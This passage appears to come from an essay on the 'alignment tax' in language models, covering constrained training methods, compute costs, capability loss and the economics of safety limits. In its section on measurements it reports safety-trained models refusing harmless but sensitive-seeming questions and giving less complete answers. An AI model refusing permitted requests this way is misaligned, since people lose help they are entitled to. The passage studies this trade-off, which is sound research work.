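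On 1,024 test prompts, the procedure was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method that needs less compute, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. These scores came from separate reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses instead, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but it means the measured trade-off depends on which models score the responses.

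Planning does become hard if the program has to choose tokens one at a time, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation of the text and is intractable to compute. A rival that steers only for reward (λ = 0) faces the same difficulty. The two also need similar amounts of computation at run time. Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance, so always drawing two responses instead of one is a 100% tax. Best-of-N has a high tax by this measure, but choosing the most helpful response takes the same N draws, and the safety limit adds only one more score for each.

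Safety constraints make training more demanding. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and compute because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Ordinary RLHF already needs the reward model and the language model. *BSO* (2026) lists several less demanding alternatives, including SafeDPO, which edits the training data by swapping the two responses whenever people preferred an unsafe one to a safe one. Agnihotri reports a constrained training method for several objectives that scales to models with many billions of parameters.

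The time needed for other safety training depends heavily on the method. *SAFEPATH* (2025) trained only eight tokens of a short safety prefix, which took 4.1 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two methods that fine-tune the model took 509.5 and 542.3 minutes. The experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) took roughly 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs. Additional training and reinforcement learning took most of that time. Reinforcement learning was slow because it generates several responses to every prompt.

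The difficulty of strict limits affects practice in one respect. A developer may want the cost of every response to stay below a threshold, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* describes the usual problem as a relaxed version that limits only the expected cost. This relaxation makes the product less safe but no less competitive. Newer methods try to recover some of the protection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) aims for a policy that is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost level. It reports responses that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitive in helpfulness, so a stricter requirement need not reduce performance much when training only approximates it.

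### Lost ability and its causes

Researchers usually define the tax on a language model's ability as the difference between its test scores before and after safety training, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. They disagree about whether this tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. It cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF, and notes that merging models reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming a loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts the tax as zero when reasoning scores don't fall.

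*Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on eight graphics processors took 10 minutes with one dataset and 15 with the other. SAFEPATH suggests that the model lost ability because one of the datasets contains refusals of harmful requests without any reasoning, which teaches the model to reason less on other tasks as well.

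*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measures helpfulness on harmless questions that seem sensitive. It compares four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Another language model judged which version gave the more helpful answer, over 1,800 prompts in six languages. On the prompts closest to the boundary of what is safe, most of the safety-trained models' losses came from refusals. On the other two sets, refusal rates hardly differed, and the safety-trained models lost mainly because their answers were less practical and less complete.

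The loss was generally larger outside English. Planning complexity can't explain that difference, because a safety limit poses the same planning problem in Korean as in English. Uneven training can probably explain it.

None of these measurements isolates any loss caused by planning hardness. The losses could plausibly come from the safety requirement itself, poorly tuned training, unnecessary refusals, or the extra models and sampled responses. A direct test would use Markov decision processes small enough to solve exactly, impose a chance constraint, and compare the rewards of the unconstrained optimum, the constrained optimum, and a practical planner. Planning hardness could explain only the gap between the last two.

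### When a rival gains by skipping the limit

A safety limit that lowers reward puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rival doesn't pay enough for the harm it causes. Suppose the courier's company has to pay L for each accident. Without a limit, it earns 20 − 0.2L a day. With a limit of 0.15 expected accidents, it earns 18 − 0.15L. At L = 20, a company with the limit earns 1 less than a rival without it, and at L = 50, it earns 0.5 more. They earn the same at L = 40, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the safety budget. A legal or commercial penalty above that level makes skipping the limit less profitable than keeping it.

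Customers can also prefer the safer product. Leike reports that human evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, because InstructGPT had been trained on human preferences to be helpful. That is a negative tax, although the comparison leaves out the effect of content restrictions. His counterexample is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. Competitors launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, but he notes that the products differed in other ways.

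*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that developers in the United States and China are rationally choosing to minimize the tax, and cites laboratories that closed their safety teams. These closures are evidence about priorities and staffing, and would be just as likely if constraints made planning no harder.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents an economic model in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. The outcome depends critically on how fast the cost of safety grows with performance. For planning, that growth depends on the safety requirement. Planning under a limit on expected cost scales with the size of the model much as planning for reward alone does, while each additional budget that must hold with a given probability multiplies the number of states. The robot benchmark shows larger losses at harder levels, but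 the limits are also tighter at those levels, so the results don't isolate the effect of capability.

According to the EA Forum entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes finding ways to pay an alignment tax, through persuasion or coordination, from reducing it. Planning theory helps with reducing it, but under the courier's 15% limit, better planning can recover at most 0.4 of the 2.0 in lost pay. The other 1.6 is lost because of the limit itself, so a company will give it up only if customers, regulators or courts make accidents expensive enough.
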